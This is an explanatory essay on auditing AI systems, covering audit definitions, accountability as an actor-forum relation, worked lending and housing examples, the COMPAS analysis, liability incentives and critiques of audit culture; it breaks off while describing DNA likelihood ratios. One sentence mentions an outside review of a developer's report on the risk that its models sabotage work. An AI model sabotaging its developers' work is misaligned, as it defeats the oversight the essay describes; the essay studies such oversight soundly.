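# Auditability of AI systems and accountability: inspection, evaluation and proof of compliance

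## What an audit is and where AI audits come from

An AI system is auditable when someone other than its maker or operator can check, from evidence, whether statements about it are true and whether it meets the rules that apply to it. Companies and public bodies use AI systems to rank job applicants, score borrowers and advise judges on bail. The people affected can rarely see how a system works or how well its maker tested it, and most of what they know comes from the maker. Buyers of shares, food and air travel are in a similar position, and there independent experts examine what the public cannot see and publish conclusions that outsiders can use. AI audits borrow much of their vocabulary from these older practices.

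### The parts of an audit

Definitions of "audit" differ more in wording than in substance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging from it how far the criteria are met, a definition reprinted in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Audit*. Auditors must not be responsible for what they audit. The engineering body IEEE has a similar definition for software, which *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) adopts for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that the purpose is to give assurance, meaning justified confidence, to those who rely on the result.

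In every audit, an auditor checks the system or practices of an auditee against criteria, which are rules, standards or stated objectives. The auditor draws a conclusion from the audit evidence, and a reader then uses that conclusion.

A hypothetical lender uses a machine-learning model to score applicants for personal loans from 0 to 100. The lender is the auditee, and the criteria are two promises in its published policy: the model does not use an applicant's postcode, and its default forecasts are accurate to within one percentage point in every ten-point band of scores. The auditor, a firm with no part in building or running the model, reads the code that feeds data into it and interviews the staff who can change it. For the 40,000 loans that the lender made two years ago, the auditor then compares the predicted and actual default rates in each band. It finds that postcode is not among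 the model's inputs. The forecasts are within one point in nine bands, but in the lowest band the model predicted that 12 percent of borrowers would default and 15 percent did. The auditor concludes that the lender keeps its promise on postcodes but breaks its promise on accuracy for the applicants with the lowest scores. A bank considering buying the loans reads the report and offers less for that band.

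An audit's conclusion covers only the criteria it used. The audit in the example did not check whether the model rejects creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, and a clean result on postcodes is no evidence either way.

### Assessment, evaluation, verification and inspection

Several terms related to "audit" have narrower or wider meanings. The scheme below follows Brundage and colleagues, except for "inspection", which has no entry in their glossary.

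| Term | Meaning | In the lender example |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Any effort to determine the properties of an AI system or its developer, rigorous or informal | All of the work below, and equally a blogger's afternoon of trial applications |
| Evaluation | Measurement or analysis of what a model, system or organisation does | Comparing forecast defaults with actual ones |
| Verification | Confirming whether one specific claim is true | Establishing that postcode is not an input |
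| Inspection | Direct examination of a system, its internals, its records or the organisation behind it | Reading the code, interviewing the staff |
| Audit | A systematic, evidence-based check against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion | The whole exercise, from the promises to the report |

The distinction between evaluation and audit causes the most trouble in practice, because AI companies publish many test scores. A score is a measurement that becomes audit evidence once an auditor compares it with a criterion and has grounds to trust how the testers produced it. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for work that verifies a developer's claims, evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, and relies on deep access to non-public information. They use "frontier" to mean general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the most capable.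 By their definition of auditing, an outsider's careful test of a public chatbot is a third-party assessment rather than an audit.

### Accountability as a relation

The consequences of an audit depend on who can act on its conclusion. In political speech, "accountability" is often just a term of praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 study of European governance, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens proposed a narrower meaning that writers on AI have since adopted. In this sense, accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor must explain and defend what it has done, the forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens's later *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality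 people praise when they call an official accountable.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some require only reporting, justification and debate. Bovens includes consequences, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even one the forum never imposes, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen secure redress without formal power to punish, and because forums also reward. The consequences may come from someone other than the forum. For example, a national audit office can expose waste but usually cannot stop it, so parliament puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the agency.

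In the lending example, the reader of the audit need not be a forum. The bank can decline the purchase, but the lender owes it an explanation only if a contract requires one. A financial regulator that reads the same report can demand an explanation of the three-point error, judge it, and fine the lender or restrict its lending. The auditor gives the regulator information it would otherwise have to collect itself.

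In *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) apply the relation to AI. They argue that it requires the actor and forum to recognise each other's authority, the forum to be able to interrogate the actor, and the forum's scrutiny to limit the actor's power. An organisation that answers only to itself is not accountable. They also describe two ways in which AI upsets the relation. A discriminatory output may stem from the training data, a programming error, misuse by the operator or a mixture of these, so no single party feels obliged to prevent it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. The second is the problem of many eyes, in which several forums judge the same actor by different standards. The AI system itself is not the actor in either case. Raji and colleagues point out that algorithms are not moral or legal agents, and that the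 organisations that design and deploy them must answer for them.

### Who audits, and when

Auditors commonly sort audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In a first-party or internal audit, the organisation checks itself. In a second-party audit, a party with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer, checks it. In a third-party audit, an independent outsider does.

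Sources define these labels differently. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call an independent auditor "external" if the auditee hires it and "third-party" if the auditee does not, as with regulators, journalists and non-profits. ISO's 2024 wording, reprinted by the European Union Agency for Railways, counts an outside firm's work on the organisation's behalf as an internal audit. A consultancy that checks the lender's model for the lender's own board could therefore fall under any of the three labels. Here, a third-party auditor is any auditor outside the auditee, whoever appoints or pays it. Brundage and colleagues use the term the same way and treat payment by the auditee as a separate risk to manage.

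Raji and colleagues observe that external auditors can often see only a model's outputs, because companies protect training data and intermediate models as trade secrets, whereas employees can examine the whole development process. However, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outside stakeholders and the public do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies seldom share the results.

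Cen and Alur distinguish retrospective audits, which examine past behaviour, from prospective ones, which take place before deployment or test a system on situations that have not yet arisen. The comparison of forecasts with two-year-old loans was retrospective. It would have been prospective if the auditor had tested the model on made-up applications before launch. Raji and colleagues favour early audits because an auditor who arrives after launch finds harm that has already happened, and because a company can still abandon a product that it has not released. However, an early auditor cannot observe some outcomes, such as the default rate, because borrowers have not yet had time to default. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers change AI systems so often that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

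### From company accounts to AI companies

Financial auditors were the first to have to audit computers. Raji and colleagues relate that when companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual procedures and worked "around the computer". In the 1970s, fraud at the Equity Funding Corporation, an American insurance and investment company, and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act spurred companies to build internal controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine the systems directly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, tightened the rules on financial reporting in the United States. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors, inspects their firms and disciplines them. Proposals for AI audits are often modeled on that board.

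The newsroom ProPublica published the best-known early audit of an algorithm in May 2016. It analyzed COMPAS, a commercial tool from the company Northpointe that rates, on a scale of 1 to 10, how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters had no access to the software. They used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014, kept the pretrial cases, and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk.

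Yet a medium or high rating meant much the same thing for both groups: 63 percent of the black defendants with such a rating reoffended, and 59 percent of the white defendants. The two findings are compatible because the groups reoffended at different rates in the data, about 51 and 39 percent. Counting the cases gives an identity:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

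Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, precision is the share of people rated medium or high who reoffend, and the miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low. If COMPAS had had the same precision and miss rate for white defendants as for black defendants, its false positive rate would still have been about 27 percent for white defendants, compared with 45 percent for black defendants. Two auditors can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same records if one requires equal precision and the other requires equal false positive rates, and ProPublica had to choose its criterion itself. Northpointe had cited its own benchmark, that a satisfactory tool should correctly rank the risk of two randomly chosen defendants at least 70 percent of the time. Northpointe's study had reported 68 percent, and ProPublica found 64 percent.

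*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, disputed the charge of bias. Three years later, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data-processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error distorted the precision figures but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity that made ProPublica's study famous remained. Barenstein could establish this because ProPublica's data were public.

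By then auditing had entered European policy. On 8 April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission presented *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which set out seven requirements for AI systems. The seventh, accountability, gives a key role to auditability, which "enables the assessment of algorithms, data and design processes". The guidelines were not binding, and the checklist that the group issued in July 2020 was for self-assessment. But the guidelines helped lead to the EU's AI Act, which created legal duties.

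Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, published their framework for internal audits in January 2020. They borrowed from aerospace the systematic search for ways in which a design can fail, and from medical devices the design history file, a running record of how a product came about. Their procedure has five stages:

- Scoping: the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it might harm.
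- Mapping: they identify the people and components involved and begin to rank possible failures.
- Artifact collection: they gather the documents that the developers should have kept, and sometimes have to write missing ones.
- Testing: they try the system against the risks that they have ranked.
- Reflection: they weigh the results against the company's principles and settle what it should do.

The paper applies the procedure to invented clients. One wants a smile detector for photo booths, which looks harmless until the mapping stage, when the auditors notice that it would exclude autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The auditors are the company's employees, and their criteria are its own ethical principles, which critics have called vague. The paper therefore presents internal audits as a complement to outside scrutiny, one that leaves documents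 for outsiders to use.

Since 2025, attention has moved from single systems to the companies that build the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues explain that a developer can cause harm through a model it uses only internally, through weak security or through poor safety decisions, none of which a test of the public product would reveal. They found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators still had only an ordinary user's access, and their assessments were one-off and focused on models, with little attention to the organisations behind them. They count among the first exceptions a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. They place this review at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

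## Auditability, transparency and explainability told apart

A competent auditor can still fail for lack of evidence. If the lender in the earlier example had thrown away its old forecasts, nobody could have compared them with the defaults that followed. "Auditability" usually means whatever makes such a comparison possible, but some writers on AI treat it as a property of the model, and others as a property of the wider system, the records, or the organisation that keeps them.

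### Four definitions

The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines state what auditability is for but do not define it. The group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) defines it as the ability of an AI system to undergo an assessment of its algorithms, data and design processes. This definition makes auditability a property of the system, but the questions in the checklist are mostly about the company's conduct, such as whether it can trace its development process and the sources of its training data.

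Li and Goel (2024), in *Making It Possible for the Auditing of AI*, include outsiders in their definition of auditability. In the wording that Verma and colleagues quote, auditability lets interested third parties "probe, understand, and review the algorithm's behavior" through the disclosure of information. Publishing a model file would not meet this standard, because reviewing the algorithm also requires information about the quality and governance of the training data, how the organisation commissioned, built and monitored the model, and the structure of responsibility around it.

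Verma and colleagues treat auditability as a property of a system together with the technical and organisational processes behind it. They hold that a system can be auditable "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable", although both qualities help.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, start from English administrative law and prefer the word "reviewability". A court that reviews an official's decision usually examines how it was made, not whether the outcome was right. It asks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, avoided even the appearance of bias, and did not hand the whole decision to someone else. The law imposes no general duty to give reasons. Cobbe and colleagues apply this approach to automated decisions in the public and private sectors. They call a decision-making process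 reviewable if the people responsible keep suitable records at every stage, from commissioning the system and building the model to making decisions and investigating them later. Reviewability is therefore a property of the whole process, of which the model is one part.

Cobbe and colleagues require records to be relevant to the forum that will judge them, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible, so an organisation that hands over every log file it has may not meet this standard. They also describe "unwitting opacity", which arises when staff never think to record the organisational side of their work. This leaves the reviewer no better off than if the information had been hidden deliberately.

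The choice between these definitions affects what auditors measure. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI audits, criticises researchers who claimed to audit systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only the model's performance, with figures such as sensitivity. Those figures don't show whether a clinic feeds the model usable images or whether doctors act sensibly on its output. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, similarly separates three questions about credit scoring: whether a score reflects the borrower's risk, whether it works with loan officers and applicants who may try to game it, and whether it distorts lending across society. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not help answer another.

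As a working definition, auditability therefore means the properties of a system, its records and the organisation behind it that make a reliable audit possible. This definition combines the system-centred definitions with Cobbe and colleagues' emphasis on records, as Verma and colleagues do. It includes the organisation because good records are of little use to an auditor whom the company will not let in. The drawback of this breadth is that "the system is auditable" becomes shorthand for a claim about several things at once.

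### Four neighbouring notions

Transparency means that information about a system is available. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, distinguish information that an operator "pushes" out unasked from information that an outsider "pulls" from the operator. They associate transparency with push, and reviewability, which they regard as similar to auditability, with pull. An operator that chooses what to publish can leave out what a critic would have asked for.

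The social network X has voluntarily published much of the code that selects posts for its users. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from the finished timeline and traced each component back through a repository of about 615,000 lines. They found 13 dead ends, where code that runs depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not release. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and have become harder since X built its language model Grok into them. The release also contained leftover code from 2023, with 36 references that an auditor could have mistaken for further dead ends. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

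Auditability does not require public disclosure either. An auditor can examine trade secrets under a duty of confidentiality, and according to the expert group's glossary, intellectual property need not always be open. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) goes further with zero-knowledge auditing, which uses cryptography to demonstrate compliance without disclosing the system.

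Explainability means that a person can understand why a system produced an output. Cobbe and colleagues argue that explanations of a model often miss the source of a problem, which may lie in the model's purpose or in a designer's mistaken assumption. An auditor can check whether a lender considered irrelevant information by looking at the factors the designers chose, the training data and the inputs, without understanding the model's inner workings. But some audit criteria do require explainability. If a lender promises to tell every refused applicant the main reason for the refusal, an auditor cannot check the stated reasons unless someone can find out the actual ones. The term "explanation" is also sometimes used more broadly. British official guidance, which Williams and colleagues summarise, lists six types of explanation, including who is responsible for a system and what data it used,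 and an auditor would treat much of this as ordinary evidence.

Traceability means that someone can reconstruct the steps that led to a result. The expert group's glossary limits the term to the path from a data input to a decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a wider sense that includes the configurations and human decisions behind a system's behaviour at a given time. In either sense, the steps may be fully known and still be wrong. *Auditable Agents* (2026), which concerns AI systems that carry out actions, requires a defensible verdict to contain the action, its context, a finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy, the component responsible, and a guarantee of the record's integrity. A trace can supply the action, the context and perhaps the responsible component. The policy has to come from elsewhere, and a forged trace can look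 as complete as a genuine one. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) raises the same difficulty in software engineering. It quotes a definition that requires each element of a product to establish "its reason for existing", but the traced record contains no means of judging whether the element has done so.

Reproducibility means that someone can obtain a result again from the same input by the same method. It helps an auditor who doubts a reported test score, because the auditor can rerun the test. But the second run will repeat any flaw in the method, and a reproducible result may not support the conclusion drawn from it. Bekavac and Mayer cite a study of neural-network methods for recommending items, all published at prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018. The researchers managed to reproduce 12 of the methods, and conceptually simple alternatives outperformed 11 of those.

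### Four cases

The differences are easiest to see in systems that have some of these qualities and lack others.

| System | Transparent | Explainable | Traceable | Reproducible | Auditable by a third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model with no record of its training | Weights yes, training no | Not from the weights alone | No | Outputs yes, training no | For behaviour; hardly for training |
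| Opaque model with complete decision logs | Only to readers of the logs | No | Decisions yes | Only if the operator kept the model | For decisions; not for the model's reasons |
| Simple scoring rule without its version history | Present rule yes, past rules no | Present scores yes, past scores no | No | Present scores yes, past scores no | For the present rule; partly for past ones |
| Fully documented system closed to outsiders | No | To insiders | To insiders | To insiders | No, until the company opens it |

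An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download it. An auditor can run any test on the model, and another auditor with the same software and settings can repeat the result. Specialists can also study its internal computations, although the weights are not themselves an explanation. But without a record of the training data, an auditor cannot confirm a claim about it, for example that it contained no copyrighted novels. The auditor could refute that claim if the model reproduced long passages from such a novel, but a model can learn from a novel without reproducing any of it.

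A lender might use an opaque model but log every application, including the inputs, the score, the decision and the name of the employee who approved it. An auditor could then count refusals among men and women, and check whether an employee reviewed each refusal as the lender's policy requires, without understanding the model. The logs would not show why the model gave a particular applicant a low score. Better record-keeping could not reveal whether the model was wrong to predict that a refused applicant would default, because that applicant never receives the loan.

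The scoring rule might belong to a council that ranks applicants for housing. The council awards 10 points for each child and 5 for each year on the waiting list, and it has deleted all earlier versions of the rule. Anyone can understand and recalculate a current score. But two years ago an applicant with two children and four years of waiting received 32 points, and today's rule would give 40. Either an official made a mistake or the council was using different weights, and no one can tell which from this case alone.

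Other old cases may help. If the council at that time gave *a* points per child and *b* per year of waiting, the applicant's score means 2*a* + 4*b* = 32. Another applicant, with one child and six years of waiting, received 28 points, so *a* + 6*b* = 28. Together the equations give *a* = 10 and *b* = 3. If dozens of other scores fit these weights, the auditor can be fairly confident about which rule the council applied, but not about who approved it or whether anyone did.

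Such a reconstruction works only because the rule is simple, with just two weights to solve for. An auditor cannot work out in this way a lost system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives along with a user's message. Operators often revise these prompts, and *Prompt Governance?* (2026), which draws together research on them, reports that frequent revisions make it hard to reconstruct which version was active at a particular moment.

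The fully documented but closed system is auditable under some definitions but not others. It can undergo an assessment, so it arguably satisfies the expert group's glossary, and the company's internal auditors can examine it thoroughly. It would fail *TEAS* (2026), a proposed standard for AI in education, which requires that independent third parties can inspect a system by means other than the vendor's own interfaces and metrics. It also fails the working definition, because the ban on outsiders is a property of the organisation. To outsiders, the documents are so far only more statements by the company. This defect is easier to fix than the council's, because a regulator with the right powers can order a company to open its archive but cannot recover records that nobody kept.

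### Auditable for which claim?

Calling a system auditable is therefore imprecise unless we specify which claim about it can be audited. A lender that buys its scoring model from a supplier may have records of every forecast and repayment. These records are enough for an auditor to calculate the model's error rates for the loans the lender made. But if the supplier kept no record of where the training data came from, the auditor cannot reliably determine its origin, even with more repayment data.

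Evidence for a single claim can also be more or less complete. Bekavac and Mayer sort the components of X's system into four tiers. In the first, the release contains both the logic and the values it uses. In the second, the logic is visible but X sets the values elsewhere. In the third, an auditor can see only that the code calls an outside service or model, and in the fourth, only the component's name. One component in the second tier reduces the scores of posts from accounts that the viewer does not follow. The published default multiplies those scores by 0.75, but X can override it, and a value of 1 would cancel the reduction. An auditor can confirm that the published code contains the step, but cannot determine how strongly it affects what people see.

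Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Audits for Trust*, assessed a whole system claim by claim. They chose the feature of Moodle, a widely used learning platform, that predicts which students will drop out of a course. Moodle is open source and adequately documented, keeps extensive logs, and highlights the indicators that most influenced a prediction, so it does well on most of the neighbouring notions. From the developers' publications the researchers drew seven claims, and they judged only three of them auditable:

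- Users can tell that an AI system made the predictions. The documentation refutes this, because the screens show that predictions are uncertain but not that an AI system calculated them.
- Stakeholders can decide whether to use the feature. This is partly true: administrators and teachers have a choice, but students apparently do not.
- The feature complies with EU data protection law. An auditor would have to read the source code to settle this, and the code is public.

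A claim can be auditable and false, as the first of these five was. The other four lacked sufficient evidence: that the predictions are accurate enough for real use, that two measures of student engagement are valid indicators of dropout, that the feature reduces dropout, and that it works equally well for learners whatever their location or finances. Moodle's mode for evaluating the model on past courses reports only a few summary figures and does not keep the individual predictions, and no test data are public.

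Fernsel and colleagues recommend that developers of such systems record predictions and anonymised training data, and give outside auditors their own form of access. An auditor could then check the claim about accuracy. Checking the claim that the feature reduces dropout would require a study of what happened to students after their teachers saw the predictions, and the researchers found no such study in the documentation.

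## The argument that accountability depends on auditability

Writers on AI connect auditability with accountability more or less tightly. The EU expert group gave auditability a "key role". Verma and colleagues write that it ensures that others can hold the designers, suppliers and operators of a system to account for how they use it and what results. For Kroll, putting accountability into practice requires records of how a system was created and how it operated. The strongest claim is that accountability for AI systems is impossible without auditability. It rests on three premises:

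1. An accountable actor answers to a forum that judges its conduct.
2. The forum cannot judge that conduct reliably on the actor's word alone, so it needs an independent check.
3. An independent check needs evidence that exists, that the checker can obtain, and that bears on a stated rule.

Auditability consists largely of having such evidence, so accountability requires auditability. Like auditability itself, this conclusion applies to each claim separately. Auditability is not sufficient for accountability, however, because a company can run a perfectly auditable system without having to answer to anyone.

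### Must the forum judge conduct?

The first premise defines accountability, but some people use the word differently. Novelli and colleagues quote the business ethicist Kaler, who describes a "purely coercive" accountability in which one party can punish another, whether or not the other explains itself. Kaler thinks this kind, if anything, deserves the name more. Elections come close to it, since voters often remove politicians based on scarce and unreliable information.

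If accountability means only exposure to punishment, it does not depend on auditability. But even in Kaler's description, punishers act when they deem someone guilty of misconduct, and without evidence they will often be wrong. Punishment gives a company no reason to behave well if the company expects the same punishment whatever it does.

### Liability and insurance

The second premise, that the actor's word is not enough, has good support. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI developers compete on capability and speed while deciding whether their own systems are too risky to release. They add that safety teams face pressure to narrow their work or approve a product early. Outsiders also find problems that developers miss. In tests before release, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found safety problems that developers then fixed. Honest companies also lose out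 when buyers can rely only on companies' claims, because a careless competitor can make the same claims more cheaply.

However, the law can sometimes hold an actor accountable without examining its conduct. Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it, no matter how careful they were. Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that recommends drug doses, and each year there is a 2 percent chance of a fault that causes $10 million of harm. A safeguard costing $60,000 a year would halve that chance, which would save the company 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 a year, in expected damages. The company would therefore buy the safeguard even if no court or auditor asked how it tests its model.

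This works only if the company expects to pay for the harm in full. More generally, a company that cares only about money buys a safeguard when

cost < *q* × *d* × min(*L*, *A*)

Here *q* is the probability that the injured people can prove what caused the harm, *d* is the reduction in the chance of harm, *L* is the size of the harm, and *A* is the most the company can pay. If patients can trace the harm to the model only half the time, the safeguard is worth $50,000 to the company, so the company no longer buys it.

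AI complicates liability by making cause hard to prove. Kroll notes that software vendors often disclaim liability and that liability is hard to establish under product safety law. A wrong dose may come from the model, from an error in the hospital's records or from a nurse who misread the screen. To show which, the patient needs logs of what the model received and recommended, the same records an auditor would want. Under strict liability, the patient still has to prove cause, though not carelessness.

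Responsibility is easier to assign when the people at fault all work for one organisation. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself after its software tried to fit a number into a format too small to hold it. The inquiry spread responsibility across several functions in the project, and no individual or team was directly to blame. Kroll observes that the European Space Agency was still certainly responsible for the loss. A court can likewise hold a company liable and leave it to sort out the blame internally. But if one company built the model, another adapted it and a hospital ran it, the court has to divide the blame itself.

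Some harms are also too large for the company to pay for. If the faulty model could cause $10 billion of harm and the company had $500 million, halving the risk would be worth $100 million a year to society but only $5 million to the company. Money cannot adequately compensate for other harms, such as a death or years of wrongful imprisonment, and any payment comes after the harm.

Insurers can set prices from past claims without inspecting anyone, as they can for motor insurance, where they have decades of claims. But the risks of the most capable AI systems are new, poorly understood and potentially catastrophic. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to supply the data that insurers need to offer cover, and report that some insurers exclude harms from AI altogether. Liability and insurance can therefore replace audits where harms are traceable, affordable and common enough to price. Elsewhere,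 a forum that wants to prevent harm needs more evidence of a company's conduct than its own word.

### Publication in place of an audit

The third premise requires evidence that the checker can obtain, and a company could meet this requirement by publishing everything. If the housing council in the earlier example published each version of its scoring rule, any applicant could recalculate a score, and nobody would need to appoint an auditor. The premise still holds in this case, because the published rules are evidence that outsiders can obtain. Accountability therefore need not depend on a professional auditor with privileged access.

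Brundage and colleagues reply that publication cannot reveal enough about the most capable AI systems. Companies' published test results rarely state the exact test conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Much of the missing detail is confidential for good reason. Developers already hold back their analyses of how a model might assist a chemical or biological attack, because attackers could use them. Even the details that companies could safely publish often need an expert to interpret them. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems and might gain from more auditing, but this does not weaken the point about attack details.

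The premise also assumes a stated rule, but Kroll argues that organisations often use AI where nobody can write the rule in advance. Courts decide whether copying was fair use, or whether consent was informed, by weighing the facts against a broad principle. The premise still holds if "rule" includes standards as loose as "reasonable care". But a company then has to decide which records to keep without knowing what a court will later consider reasonable.

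### When nobody acts on the findings

Evidence has an effect only if someone uses it. In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues examined which AI audits had led to consequences such as fines, bans and reforms. They collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with selected work by journalists, civil society groups, government bodies, law firms and consultancies. They count any independent assessment that examines a specific target and aims at accountability as an audit, so they include tests by outsiders that Brundage and colleagues would not.

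Most of the academic papers concentrated on measurement. Among those that tested a product, model or algorithm, 32.5 percent of the abstracts mentioned bias and 14 percent mentioned accountability, and the effects were often unclear. There were exceptions. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of commercial software that classifies faces by gender, led to improvements in the products, and an audit of the image collection 80 Million Tiny Images led to its withdrawal. Outside universities, the consequences were easier to find:

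| Auditor | Target | Who could compel a change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists at ProPublica and The Markup | Facebook's advertising tools | US Department of Justice | Settlement requiring Facebook to stop using one tool for housing advertisements |
| American Civil Liberties Union | Algorithm that cut welfare for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho | A court | Injunction against the cuts |
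| Foxglove, a non-profit law firm | British Home Office's algorithm for sorting visa applications | A court, had the case gone on | The Home Office abandoned the algorithm after Foxglove sued |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | TikTok's use of children's data | The Commissioner | Fine of £12.7 million |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Facial recognition and other AI | Nobody, on the institute's findings alone | Influence on policy, but no specific change traced to an audit |

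The first four auditors either had legal powers or took their findings to someone who did, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology can only make recommendations.

Birhane and colleagues judge that journalists achieved the most, although they had little access to the systems they studied. The journalists scraped websites, read public records and collected data that users donated. Consultancies worked for the organizations they audited, which could have shown them far more, yet the effects of their audits were mostly unclear. Better access to evidence therefore does not reliably produce more accountability. Birhane and colleagues think an audit achieves more when it names a specific target and makes specific demands.

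But their comparison is uneven. They searched the academic literature broadly but chose prominent organisations in the other fields, so they would have missed many newspaper investigations that had no effect. An academic paper may take years to have an effect, and a consultancy's confidential report may change a product without outsiders knowing. The cases show that audits with little access can succeed, but not how often they do.

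A forum may also have the power to act and decline to use it. The financial regulator in the lending example could read that the model underestimates defaults by three points and file the report without acting on it. The lender would then face no consequences, even though the auditor had done everything right. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveys audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation, and concludes that audits alone are unlikely to achieve accountability for algorithms. It calls for sustained attention to the design of the institutions around the auditor.

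Audits cannot establish some harms, even when the forum is willing. Birhane and colleagues give the examples of people censoring themselves because they feel watched and power accumulating in a few companies. Testing a single system would not establish whether either has happened. Birhane and colleagues think opponents of these harms will need moral or rights-based arguments.

### Michael Power's critique

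In the argument for auditability, evidence is something that an organisation has, or could easily keep, and that an auditor then reads. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, has disputed this since the 1990s. He describes an audit as "an active process of making things auditable" (quoted by Verma and colleagues), in which organisations rearrange their work so that auditors will have something to check.

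*The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, and argues that these demands are in tension with what audits can do. It also argues that audits impose their own values on the organisation, often with unintended consequences.

A lender that uses an AI model could go wrong in this way without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose a regulator wants the lender's staff to think carefully about each application the model refuses. Careful thought is hard to observe, so the auditor checks whether an employee has approved each refusal. The lender adds an approval button to the screen, and the staff press it. At the end of the year, the log contains approvals for all 8,000 refusals, the auditor reports full compliance, and the regulator turns to other lenders. If each approval took four seconds, the staff spent about nine hours that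 year reviewing refusals. The lender has changed its work to fit what the auditor can count, and the regulator is reassured even though nobody checked whether the staff thought carefully about the refusals.

In *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture* (2026), the two anthropologists describe similar changes in British universities. They recall constant pressure to focus on what auditors measured, such as efficiency savings and productivity, at the expense of teaching, research and the care of students. Schools, charities and professional bodies also had to produce paper trails and minutes to prepare for inspection. Shore and Wright disliked the change, and their account does not measure how much teaching suffered, but it shows that audits can take time away from the work they are supposed to protect.

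Power accepts that audits are needed. In an article for The Independent about his pamphlet *The Audit Explosion*, he wrote that business and the public sector tend strongly towards fraud and waste without strict external oversight. He objected that Britain had extended a narrow kind of audit too far and let it displace more public, local and face-to-face kinds of accountability. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) tries to explain why auditing keeps spreading despite such criticism. He outlines a model in which keeping an audit trail shapes the people who keep it, so that they go on producing auditable records.

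His critique raises a concern about the conclusion without refuting the three premises. If a forum can judge only on auditable evidence, organisations will supply that evidence, and the forum may overlook whatever it leaves out. Defenders of audits see a benefit in organisations adapting to them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an independent review may invest earlier in safeguards.

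Which effect is stronger depends largely on how closely the criterion matches what the forum cares about. A lender that must forecast defaults to within one percentage point has a reason to forecast better, although it could also meet the target by lending only to people whose repayments are easy to predict. A requirement to record approvals gives the lender a reason to keep records, but not to forecast better. Kroll notes that many organisations certified as following good security practice have nevertheless suffered data breaches. Power would expect this, although a fair test would also need the breach rate among uncertified organisations.

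### Audit washing

Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that lend credibility to an inadequate system. The term often implies a deliberate attempt to mislead, but a weak standard can mislead readers who trust it even when nobody intends it to. Goodman and Trehu (2022) warn in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* that audits will not make companies and public agencies accountable while the meaning of "audit" is ambiguous and the standards are inadequate.

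HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit one of its products. According to Birhane and colleagues, HireVue set the scope of the audit and drew criticism for misrepresenting the results. HireVue announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after a privacy group had filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission.

American courts provide a better documented case, in which nobody need have intended to mislead. Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse DNA from crime scenes, often a mixture from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio:

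likelihood ratio = P(DNA data, if the suspect contributed) / P(DNA data, if an unknown person contributed instead)

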